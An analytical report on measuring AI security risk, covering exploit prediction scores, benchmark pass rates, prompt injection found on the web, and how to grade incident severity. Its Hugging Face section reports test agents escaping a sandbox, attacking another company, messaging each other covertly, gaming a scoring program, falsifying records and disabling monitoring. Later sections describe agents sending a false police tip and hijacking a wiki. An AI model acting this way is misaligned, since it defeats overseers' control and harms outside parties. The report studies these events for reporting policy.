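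*Whose Risks Count?* already uses part of this design. It compares each incident with the company filing in force when it happened, so companies can't get credit for naming a risk afterwards. But companies normally name a risk without stating how often they expect it to occur, which makes their filings hard to score.

The experts should also have to beat a simple forecast that next year will be the same as this year. Suppose the companies had 40 data leaks through prompt injection this year, at a total cost of $2 million. The experts predict 100 leaks and $20 million for next year, and the real figures are 80 leaks and $16 million. The experts' predictions were too high by a factor of 1.25 on both measures, while the simple forecast was too low by a factor of two for leaks and eight for cost, so the experts were clearly more accurate.

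The same exercise could test explanations for the current gaps between expert rankings and incident counts. If defences explain the low count for prompt injection, the companies should see many attempts and few successes, provided they also record the attacks they block. If memory poisoning has a low count because it is new, experts who rank it highly should predict a rise, and the rise should happen.

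OWASP could also use the results to replace its chosen weights with measured ones. If two forecasts are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight for each is inversely proportional to its average squared error. The present weights, 75% for the expert vote and 25% for incident data, would be right if the typical error of a forecast based on past incidents were about 1.7 (√3) times that of the experts. If the two were equally accurate, each should get 50%, and if the experts' errors were twice as large, the vote should get 20%.

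## Whether scores and test results predict harm in use

A security team that distrusts expert rankings can instead rank its weaknesses by severity score, or its AI systems by attack success rate, the share of test attacks that succeed. Both methods assume that a higher number means more harm in use. Researchers can check this assumption for ordinary software because they have records of which flaws attackers exploited, but they have much less evidence to check it for AI systems.

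### How many high-scoring flaws attackers exploit

The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a list of software flaws with evidence of exploitation, and security companies keep longer ones. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counts 495 flaws that the company VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026. For the same six months, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 239 flaws on its own list and 82 on CISA's. A company that checks only CISA's list can therefore miss most of the flaws known to be exploited. VulnCheck runs decoys, which are real vulnerable machines that it watches for attacks. It recorded attacks on 61 of its 495 flaws, and only 12 of those 61 had reached CISA's list.

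These lists cover past attacks. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, FIRST runs both EPSS and CVSS. The inputs to EPSS include a flaw's age, vendor and CVSS metrics, online mentions of it and any public code that exploits it. A machine-learning model learns which features tended to precede past attacks, and the scores change daily. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* describes the June 2026 version, which covers more than 318,000 flaws. That version scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for the previous one, on a measure where a perfect ranking would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025.

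Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares EPSS with a common rule, which is to fix every flaw that scores 7 or more under CVSS. Scaled to a company with 1,000 flaws, the 2025 figures look like this:

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Of these, flaws with exploitation in the next 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 507 | about 30 |
| EPSS, with a cut-off that catches a similar number | 60 | about 28 |

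Attackers would exploit about 41 of the 1,000 flaws that month. The CVSS rule covers three-quarters of those, but 94% of the work goes into flaws with no recorded exploitation that month.

High scores still help somewhat to predict exploitation. Flaws that scored 7 or more made up half of all flaws but three-quarters of exploited ones, so they were nearly three times as likely to be exploited as lower-scoring flaws. This comparison comes from a company that helps develop EPSS and sells support for it. The comparison also counts attempts as exploitation. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, explain that the data behind EPSS include attacks on decoys, which harm nobody.

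Other counts give smaller shares, partly because they are calculated from different numbers. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports Google's figures, and Empirical Security (2026) estimates how many flaws attackers ever exploit.

| Count | Exploited flaws | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, January to August 2026 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 and already exploited | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | 0.23% |
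| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | Flaws of any age with their first evidence of exploitation | Flaws published in those six months | 1.4% |
| Empirical Security, May 2026 | Flaws ever exploited | All published flaws | about 2.5% |

The last figure is hard to reconcile with the company's 2025 article, which counted about 12,000 flaws with exploitation activity every month. That was already 5% of the 239,000 flaws that had CVSS scores at the time. The lower figure may be based on a narrower definition of exploitation.

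An exploited flaw is also unlikely to affect any particular company. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of exploited flaws never appeared in more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% appeared in more than 10%.

### What exploit prediction leaves out

EPSS can only score a flaw after somebody publishes it, which is sometimes too late. About 23% of the flaws VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication. Hellsten and colleagues also cite a test of EPSS against CISA's list, in which only 19.9% of the flaws that attackers later exploited had ever passed an EPSS probability of 50%, and more than 22% had no EPSS score before the exploitation. These results are compatible with the savings in the first table, because a company can act on probabilities well below 50%.

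FIRST's *What is EPSS?* warns that EPSS "should never be treated as a risk score". EPSS estimates the probability of exploitation but not the damage, which can be large even when the probability is small. Hellsten and colleagues give the example of devices in electrical substations, which have very low EPSS scores because criminals would struggle to make money from attacking them, even though an attack could cause an expensive blackout.

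To compare such flaws over a year, Hellsten and colleagues assume that the 30-day probability stays the same:

chance in a year = 1 − (1 − chance in 30 days)^(365/30)

A 1% score becomes an 11.5% chance of exploitation somewhere in the world. If the attacks reach 0.02% of organisations, the chance for an average organisation is about 1 in 43,000.

### Whether AI-assisted attackers changed this in 2026

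AI could make the old exploitation rates useless if it let attackers turn many more flaws into working attacks. In May 2026, Google reported the first confirmed case in which criminals used AI to build an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with their use of the exploit.

Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly average. But the number of flaws that researchers and companies disclosed each month also more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. VulnCheck found a smaller increase in exploitation. Its list grew 10% faster than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. As a result, the ratio of newly exploited to published flaws fell from 1.9% to 1.4% in a year,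 according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026).

The ratio can fall even if attackers are not losing interest. AI helps researchers find more flaws, which increases the denominator at once, but attackers may take months or years to exploit them. Some of the flaws published in 2026 will join the lists later.

Attackers also seem to be getting faster. VulnCheck's median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found an average of only three days for high-severity flaws in the third quarter. VulnCheck's figure is much longer partly because it includes old flaws that attackers have only recently started to use. But the number of flaws exploited soon after publication has barely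 changed. About 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, compared with 196 in the half-year group from 2024 and 194 in the one from 2025.

Flaws found by AI tend to be more severe than others, but so far they have not been exploited noticeably more often. Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably discovered let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 39% of the probable AI discoveries low risk, compared with 69% of the others. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. With only 14 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%, and attackers have had little time to exploit many of these flaws.

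Rapid7 found evidence that attackers used AI in 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter. The true share may be higher, since investigators can't always tell whether they did. Rapid7's *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks* concludes that attackers are adopting AI agents more slowly than the technology is developing. The 2026 data suggest that attackers are exploiting flaws faster and somewhat more often, but they still don't exploit most flaws.

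### What a pass or fail result hides

Tests of AI systems have no equivalent of EPSS. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79%) relied mainly or only on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those justified the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

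On a pass-or-fail test, an assistant that reveals a supplier's phone number does as badly as one that sends out the whole customer file. Most benchmarks differ from real use in other ways. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of them looked only for known kinds of failure and 143 tested only a single exchange, although an agent may take dozens of steps before anything goes wrong.

They propose weighting each failure rate by how common the request is in real use:

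estimated frequency = failure rate × share of real requests of that kind

For example, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, failed to refuse 19.4% of test requests for sexual content and 15.2% of those involving violence or extremism. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual requests made up 5.9% of the total and violent or extremist ones 0.8%. Despite the similar test results, the estimated frequency of failures is therefore about ten times higher for sexual content, at 1.15% of all requests compared with 0.12%.

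The same calculation works for attacks. Suppose a wholesaler has two assistants, and test emails with hidden instructions succeed against each 2% of the time.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Whose emails it reads | Anyone's | Registered suppliers' |
| Emails a year | 1 million | 1 million |
| Emails with hidden instructions | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 100 |
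| Successes at 2% | 20 | 2 |
| Expected loss at $5,000 each | $100,000 | $10,000 |

A and B have the same test result, but A's expected loss is ten times higher. If B could also pay invoices and each successful attack on it cost $50,000, the expected losses would be equal. The company therefore needs to know the cost of a successful attack as well as the number of attempts.

### From a failure rate to a sum of money

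Yu and colleagues also try to estimate losses. They take a medium-sized chatbot service with 3.65 million queries a year and ask what it might owe if the model reproduced copyrighted text:

3.65 million queries × 1% × 0.6% × 0.2% × $31,591 = about $14,000 a year

The 1% is the share of real queries that resemble jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions. The 0.6% is the model's failure rate on a benchmark, and the 0.2% is the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit. Yu and colleagues present the answer, $10,000, only as an order of magnitude. They note that most jailbreaks have nothing to do with copyright, so the 1% is probably too high.

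The $31,591 may be much too low, however, because it averages past damages awards on a logarithmic scale, which gives the few very large awards little weight. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary mean is about $400,000, and the expected liability is about $180,000 a year. The benchmark measured only the failure rate in this calculation, and the choice of average changes the result by a factor of 13.

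Weighting by past use works better for ordinary requests than for attacks. People who ask a chatbot about violence don't choose their questions according to its benchmark results, but criminals look for targets that are easy or profitable. If criminals learned that B could pay invoices, B might soon receive as many hidden instructions as A.

### Prompt injection on the public web

Researchers have started to measure how often an agent would come across prompt injection outside a laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. It confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one affected page per 100,000 addresses. About 70% of the injected instructions were in parts of a page that human visitors do not see.

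This rate cannot be compared directly with an attack success rate. The crawl divides affected pages by all addresses, whereas an agent test divides successful attacks by attempted ones, and every attempt contains an attack by design. A test could report 50% and a crawl 0.001%, and both could be right. Multiplying them gives the number of injections an agent would obey. If it opened a million pages that resembled those in the crawl, it would meet about ten affected pages:

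| Success rate in an agent test | Affected pages whose instructions the agent would obey, per million opened |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |

Most of the prompt injections Google found on public web pages would probably do little damage. Its researchers searched a public web archive for known injection patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives, according to SecurityWeek. They found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to influence search results, and some attempts to steal data or delete files. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as calling one file-deleting instruction "unlikely to succeed".

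Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google scanned 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month. Malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to daily.dev. Part of that rise may be because Google scanned more pages.

The true rate may also be higher. Khodayari and Acharya started from 3,963 known phrases, so their search could miss instructions that were disguised or in other languages. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) quotes their warning that the result is a "lower bound estimate". Google left out social media, and neither study covers private email, which an attacker would use to reach the wholesaler's assistant. Attackers can also put their instructions on pages that agents are especially likely to open, so an agent may encounter them more often than a crawler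 does.

AI providers could use their own logs to count the prompt injections per million documents, emails and web pages that their agents read, and report separately how many of those injections the agents followed.

### What AI vendors agree to fix

A company's rules for reporting security flaws show which test results it treats as problems. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. They found no channel for reporting flaws at 96 vendors, and only 48 had policies that mentioned AI weaknesses. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some of the main weaknesses.

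| Weakness | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up answers | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 359 papers from four security conferences and with 320 cases from the AI Incident Database, up to December 2024, that involved these vendors. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%, but few vendors accept reports about either. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) corresponded to categories with less than 10% of the incidents. However, model extraction and related attacks were the subject of a quarter of the papers, and several large vendors gave model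 theft a lot of attention.

Vendors write their reporting policies to find flaws they can repair, not to rank harm. OpenAI says it excludes problems with a model's behaviour because it cannot fix them one at a time. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. A vendor could agree that misinformation does more harm than model theft and still accept reports only about theft.

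The incident data, which come mainly from the news, are also a poor measure of technical attacks. Anyone can see a chatbot's false answer, but a company may never notice that somebody has copied its model. The comparison therefore shows that research papers and vendor policies are poor guides to which AI failures reach the news, but it doesn't show whether they are poor guides to which failures do the most damage. The data also end before companies gave agents as much access to email and payments as they have in 2026.

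### Easier routes and attackers who adapt

People who think tests overstate risk point out that attackers can use simpler methods than the ones tested. In 2025, 43.9% of the incidents in Rapid7 (2026) involved valid accounts without multi-factor authentication, a second check at login such as a code on a phone. A criminal who can log in to the wholesaler's customer database with a stolen password has no reason to try hidden text on the assistant. Test attacks might therefore succeed against the assistant half the time even if no real attacker ever uses it to leak data.

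The opposing view is that tests understate risk because real attackers learn. Suppose a benchmark contains ten versions of a hidden instruction, nine that never work and one that works 20% of the time. The average success rate is 2%. Attackers who discover the working version will stop using the others and succeed 20% of the time, ten times the benchmark average. This weakness is common in AI tests, since 186 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed use fixed data.

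Attackers can quickly adopt a method that works against ordinary software. After an AI research agent found a serious flaw in a remote-access product, Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within a week.

Both views can be right about the same assistant at different times. If the wholesaler introduces multi-factor authentication, stolen passwords become less useful and some attackers may turn to the assistant. Harm through the assistant would then rise even though its test result had not changed. A company that dismissed its assistant's weaknesses on the basis of last year's incidents should therefore reassess them whenever it blocks an easier method of attack.

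### Linking tests, attempts and losses

To settle how well tests predict harm, researchers would need to follow the same systems from the test into use. For each version of an assistant, they would record the test result, the number of sessions, the attempted attacks, the successes and the losses. Suppose two assistants had these results:

| | Assistant C | Assistant D |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in tests | 20% | 2% |
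| Attempts per 100,000 sessions | 10 | 200 |
| Successes | 2 | 4 |
| Average loss per success | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Total loss | $2,000 | $200,000 |

The tests predicted the success rate per attempt exactly, but D lost 100 times as much as C. If most systems looked like this, companies could use tests to compare defences but not to rank risks. If 40 of 200 attacks on D had succeeded instead, the real success rate would be 20%, ten times the rate in the test. Repeating the test with the attackers' own methods would show whether they had adapted.

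If attackers are instead using easier routes, they should make few attempts on the assistants while they keep stealing the same kind of data from the same companies by other means. After a company closes one of those routes, attempts on its assistant should rise.

Attempts are hard to count because detectors miss some of them. Companies could have people check a random sample of the sessions that the detector did not flag. They could also follow VulnCheck's example and set up decoy assistants with invented customer records and no access to anything real. They could then count every attack on a decoy as an attempt and divide the total by the number of days the decoys were online.

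Losses would take longer to measure than success rates. A few hundred attempts are enough to distinguish a 2% success rate from a 20% one, but four successes are too few to estimate the average loss if one case in a thousand costs $50 million. EPSS could use data on about 12,000 flaws with exploitation activity each month. A large AI provider might see enough attempts to build a similar model for prompt injection, but the companies that use its agents would have to supply the data on losses.

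## Whether severity means the harm done or the harm that was possible

Two people can agree on all the harm an incident did and still disagree about how severe it was. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. The known damage was small. California officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, but three months later the state sued OpenAI over it. The break-in would rank near the bottom by actual harm but could rank near the top by possible harm.

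### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out attacks, to measure their full ability. It kept the agents in a closed test environment, but some of them got out and attacked Hugging Face, which counted more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

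OpenAI then let in outside researchers, mainly from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal the test answers, as early accounts had said. Some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions. METR found successful falsifications, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

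The damage is less well documented than the agents' behaviour. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes limited monetary harm and no physical injury.

### The same break-in under five tests

| Test | What it depends on | Result for the break-in |
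|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Serious harm of certain kinds | Unclear |
| EU code of practice | A cybersecurity breach or serious harm | Probably a breach, but the model chiefly responsible was unreleased |
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception | Below the threshold, according to state officials |
| US guidance of October 2026 | Loss of the operator's control | A control incident |
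| The five-level harm scale from the survey of 272 experts | Actual harm | Probably minor |

The last row is an estimate. On that scale, a loss of $10,000 to $1 million is minor, and investigating a breach of this size probably cost at least $10,000. If the cost passed $1 million, or the agents took more than 1,000 people's identifiable data, the harm would count as substantial.

**California.** SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

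1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury"
2. harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
3. loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury"
4. a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring

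The first three categories require actual harm, and lawmakers chose this deliberately. An analysis by the California Legislature lists an amendment that narrowed some of the categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". A break-in that cost $1 million would reach 0.1% of the $1 billion property threshold.

The fourth kind requires no harm, but the deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably meets the first condition, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They consider the second the hardest to meet, because an event that did so little damage is far from mass injury.

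Arnold and Llerena were also unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI at all, because in July nobody had said publicly whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. METR's discovery of falsified records makes deception more plausible, although the agents were mainly trying to fool a scoring program. But METR published on 26 August, and OpenAI knew about the break-in by 21 July, so a 15-day deadline would have passed by 5 August. Arnold and Llerena object that whether the law requires a report depends on facts that would emerge only from the report or a later investigation. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

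A deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

**The European Union.** Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
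- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- "serious harm to property or the environment"

The break-in might qualify as harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental rights if the agents took personal data. The published facts are not enough to decide either question.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, fits the event better. Its deadlines include five days for reporting a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for reporting serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. However, the AI Act's reporting duty for general-purpose models begins when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the break-in was an internal one it had never released.

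EU officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their hacking incidents before disclosing the incidents publicly (Foo, 2026). That early notice may have been voluntary.

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices in October, after the break-in. Under their definition, a control incident occurs when an agent's significant uninstructed actions compromise the operator's limits, which can be "explicit or implicit". The event "may or may not affect an external party". The break-in clearly qualifies. The message board might have qualified even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face, because it defeated OpenAI's attempt to isolate them.

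This differs from what NIST staff had proposed five months earlier. In their May slides, Raunak and Cihon counted an attack on an AI system if it "actually or imminently" put the system in danger, but counted a malfunction only if it caused harm.

### Two meanings of "near miss"

NIST, NSA and CISA define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. Under this definition, the agent nearly escaped control. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) instead defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not.

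The two definitions can classify an ordinary event differently. Suppose a wholesaler's AI assistant tries to split a $30,000 invoice to avoid an approval rule. If the payment system rejects the smaller payments, the event is a near miss under both definitions. If the payments go through and the supplier receives exactly what it was owed, the event is a control incident under the US agencies' definition but a near miss under the 2025 paper's, because nobody lost anything. A register that combines reports under both definitions would count the same event as both a control incident and a near miss.

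The US definition also leaves out actions caused by prompt injection. If OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face because of a stranger's hidden text, the damage could have been the same, but the agencies would not have treated those actions as the primary cause of a control incident. A severity scale for control incidents therefore can't rank all of a company's AI security risks. It would leave out the wholesaler's leak of 40 customer records, which began with hidden text in an email.

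Control incidents don't have a common severity scale yet either, and NIST, NSA and CISA leave the scoring to each organisation for now. They name two factors that affect severity: what the agents did, and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company. These factors don't give a company a way to score a near miss that affected nothing.

NIST's report on its May workshop, IR 8621, covers work that severity scores depend on, because nobody can grade an agent's actions if the company has not kept the logs. The more than 400 participants described gaps in how organisations prepare for AI incidents and respond to them. NIST's summary lists future work on monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information and deciding which tasks fall to developers, deployers and users.

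### Harmless actions that went unnoticed for months

The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 did less damage than the break-in. One of its models submitted 20 visa applications on the real website, but the State Department processed none of them. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and that the police heard about it in early October. The police criticised the delay.

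These events would get the lowest grade, or close to it, on any scale of actual harm. But if severity includes what could have happened, the delay in noticing them matters. An agent that sends one false report a day will have sent two if its operator notices after two days, and 60 if the operator notices after two months. Hugging Face, by contrast, announced its breach five days after the attack began, according to METR's timeline.

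Detection was the slowest part of the police case, taking about two months. The White House's AI task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but that rule would have saved at most a few weeks here, because Anthropic could not report the incident before detecting it.

In a similar case, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered the activity. The Next Web points out that no reporting deadline clearly applied because there was no measurable harm, although OpenAI did report the incident to the European Commission.

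### Why some people grade by actual harm

Outsiders can check actual harm. Hugging Face can count the hours its engineers spent on the break-in and the records the agents copied, and an auditor can review the same evidence. Possible harm is easier to exaggerate. A company that sells security products has a reason to describe every intrusion as a near catastrophe, but it would struggle to fabricate evidence of actual damage.

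Actual losses can also be added up. If ten incidents cost $50,000 each, they cost $500,000 in total. Possible losses can't be added this way. If ten attempted attacks on the wholesaler could each have exposed all 60,000 of its customers, the sum would be 600,000 exposed customers, ten times as many as the company has.

A threshold based on actual harm also limits the number of reports. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the state never meant SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

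Actual harm is easy to understate, though hard to inflate. If a company never checks whether an agent copied its customers' data, it will have no data loss to report. Some databases, such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker, make this worse by giving unreported harm the same label as no harm. A grade for actual harm therefore needs a date and a separate label for "unknown". In July, "unknown" would have been the right label for data loss at Hugging Face.

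Arnold and Llerena make a more basic objection to harm thresholds in reporting laws. A law that covers only events with many deaths or enormous damage will give the government little information it would not have gotten anyway.

### Why others grade by possible harm

Suppose ten companies use the same assistant, and the same hidden instruction works against all of them. In nine cases the assistant sends the attacker 40 customers' records, and in the tenth it happens to send all 60,000. Graded by actual harm, nine leaks are minor and one is substantial. Supporters of grading by possible harm would give all ten the same grade, because the companies had the same weakness and need the same repair, and luck would otherwise determine which of them fix it first.

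State officials have used this kind of argument about the Hugging Face break-in. A coalition of state attorneys general warned that similar conduct could pose serious risks to the public (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's lawsuit of 16 November also depends largely on risk. The state argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance because its practices could endanger infrastructure, institutions and the public, and also accuses the company of deceiving people about safety (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and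 that it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

California's two positions are compatible because its emergency office applied a reporting test that mostly requires actual harm, while its attorney general is suing over danger to the public. But anyone who used the reporting threshold to measure severity would have missed the event that led to the lawsuit.

The hard part of judging what harm was possible is deciding how much of the outcome was luck. Hugging Face itself stopped the attack. Little more could have happened if its monitoring would catch nearly every such intrusion, but the possible harm was much greater if an engineer just happened to look at the right screen at the right moment. The outcome was the same either way, so only an investigation can show which explanation is correct.

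Even after an investigation, an estimate of possible harm can depend on a tiny probability that nobody can measure. Suppose two reviewers assess a break-in that cost $50,000:

| Possible outcome | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 90% | 90.9% |
| $5 million | 9% | 9% |
| $500 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss | $5.5 million | $1.0 million |

The reviewers differ by less than one percentage point on the probability of the worst outcome, but the first reviewer's estimate of the expected loss is more than five times the second's. This is the strongest reason not to define possible harm in law as a sum of money.

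### What near-miss reporting would cost

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments require developers to report near misses as well as incidents, including those during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends that developers preserve specified data, make it easier to trace actions to the agent that took them, draw up plans to fix failures and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

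Critics worry about the burden of reporting near misses, which depends mainly on how broadly the law defines them. Suppose a developer runs 10 million agent sessions a year and each report takes ten hours. If one session in 100,000 counts as a near miss, the developer has to write 100 reports a year, about half of one person's job. If one in 1,000 counts, it has to write 10,000, which would take about 50 people working full time. The agency that receives them might then overlook the few that matter. The rules would also have to define how to group related sessions, so that 700 agents joining one attack don't produce 700 reports.

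Arnold and Llerena suggest reducing the burden of reporting by letting companies send a short notice first and the details later, and report less urgent events periodically in anonymous totals. Only the most severe incidents would need a rapid response. They also warn that if the duty to report depends on a company's own risk assessments, and those assessments don't have to meet a minimum standard, companies could avoid reporting by assessing less.

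Lawsuits also deter candid reporting. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff can learn from a candid report what a company knew and when. In its case against OpenAI, California cites the company's disclosure that agents inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. GovAI recommends piloting a "safe harbor", which would give companies some legal protection when they report early and honestly. If the protection is too broad, a careless company could use a report to escape responsibility. A narrower version could bar the state from using the report itself as evidence but still let it prove the same facts from the company's logs.

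### Who investigates

GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. CSET had proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents before the break-in. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log cases of agent misbehaviour and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. METR had documented dozens of other incidents at major AI companies.

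METR's work at OpenAI shows how much a voluntary investigation can leave out. Three researchers spent six days on the company's premises. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it noted every removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, but OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. METR also acknowledges that it considered whether a critical report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its edits.

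These limits matter for grading possible harm. Arnold and Llerena list questions still open in July, including how hard it was to get out of the test environment, how the agents' safeguards differed from those on public models, and how much effort it took to stop the agents. If the attack was possible only because OpenAI had switched off its filters, it is weaker evidence of danger from OpenAI's public products.

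A rule that requires investigations of "sufficiently serious" events is also circular, because possible harm often becomes clear only after an investigation. Regulators could avoid this by basing the decision to investigate on facts available in the first few days. For example, they could investigate whenever an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission, whatever the damage.

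### A score with two parts

A register could record actual and possible harm separately, rating both on the same five levels, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Actual harm would be the highest level reached by a stated date, or "unknown". Possible harm would be the highest level the harm could plausibly have reached if one thing that limited the damage had failed, while the attacker's or agent's abilities and access stayed the same. Raters would have to name that one thing so that others could challenge their choice.

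These illustrative scores use the harm scale from the expert survey:

| Event | Actual | Possible | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler's leak in March | 2 | 3 | The assistant sent only 40 of 60,000 records |
| Attempted leak in April | 1 | 3 | The mail filter blocked the message |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 2 (provisional) | 3 or 4 | Hugging Face detected the attack |
| 20 visa applications | 1 | 1 | The department did not process them |

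The break-in would get a 4 for possible harm if the agents could have reached more than a million people's data, and a 3 if they could have reached fewer. The visa applications get a 1 because even processing all 20 would probably have cost less than $10,000. A strange event can therefore still get a low score under the one-failure rule.

Averaging the two parts would be a mistake because incidents that need different responses could get the same score. The United States has a general score for cyber incidents, which the Cyber Policy Portal describes as a weighted average between 0 and 100. If the wholesaler gave actual and possible harm equal weight, April's attempted leak would average 2, and so would a leak that did minor harm and could not have been worse. But the wholesaler would need to make an urgent repair after the attempted leak, because the assistant still obeys hidden instructions,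 and would mostly need to compensate the people affected by the minor one. People need the actual score to add up past losses and the possible score to decide what to repair first.

### Testing whether raters agree

The first test would be whether different people score the same event the same way. Two analysts could independently rate 60 events from written case files, and researchers could calculate a weighted kappa for each part of the score. They should also report agreement on harmful events separately, because easy agreement on harmless events could hide disagreement about harmful ones.

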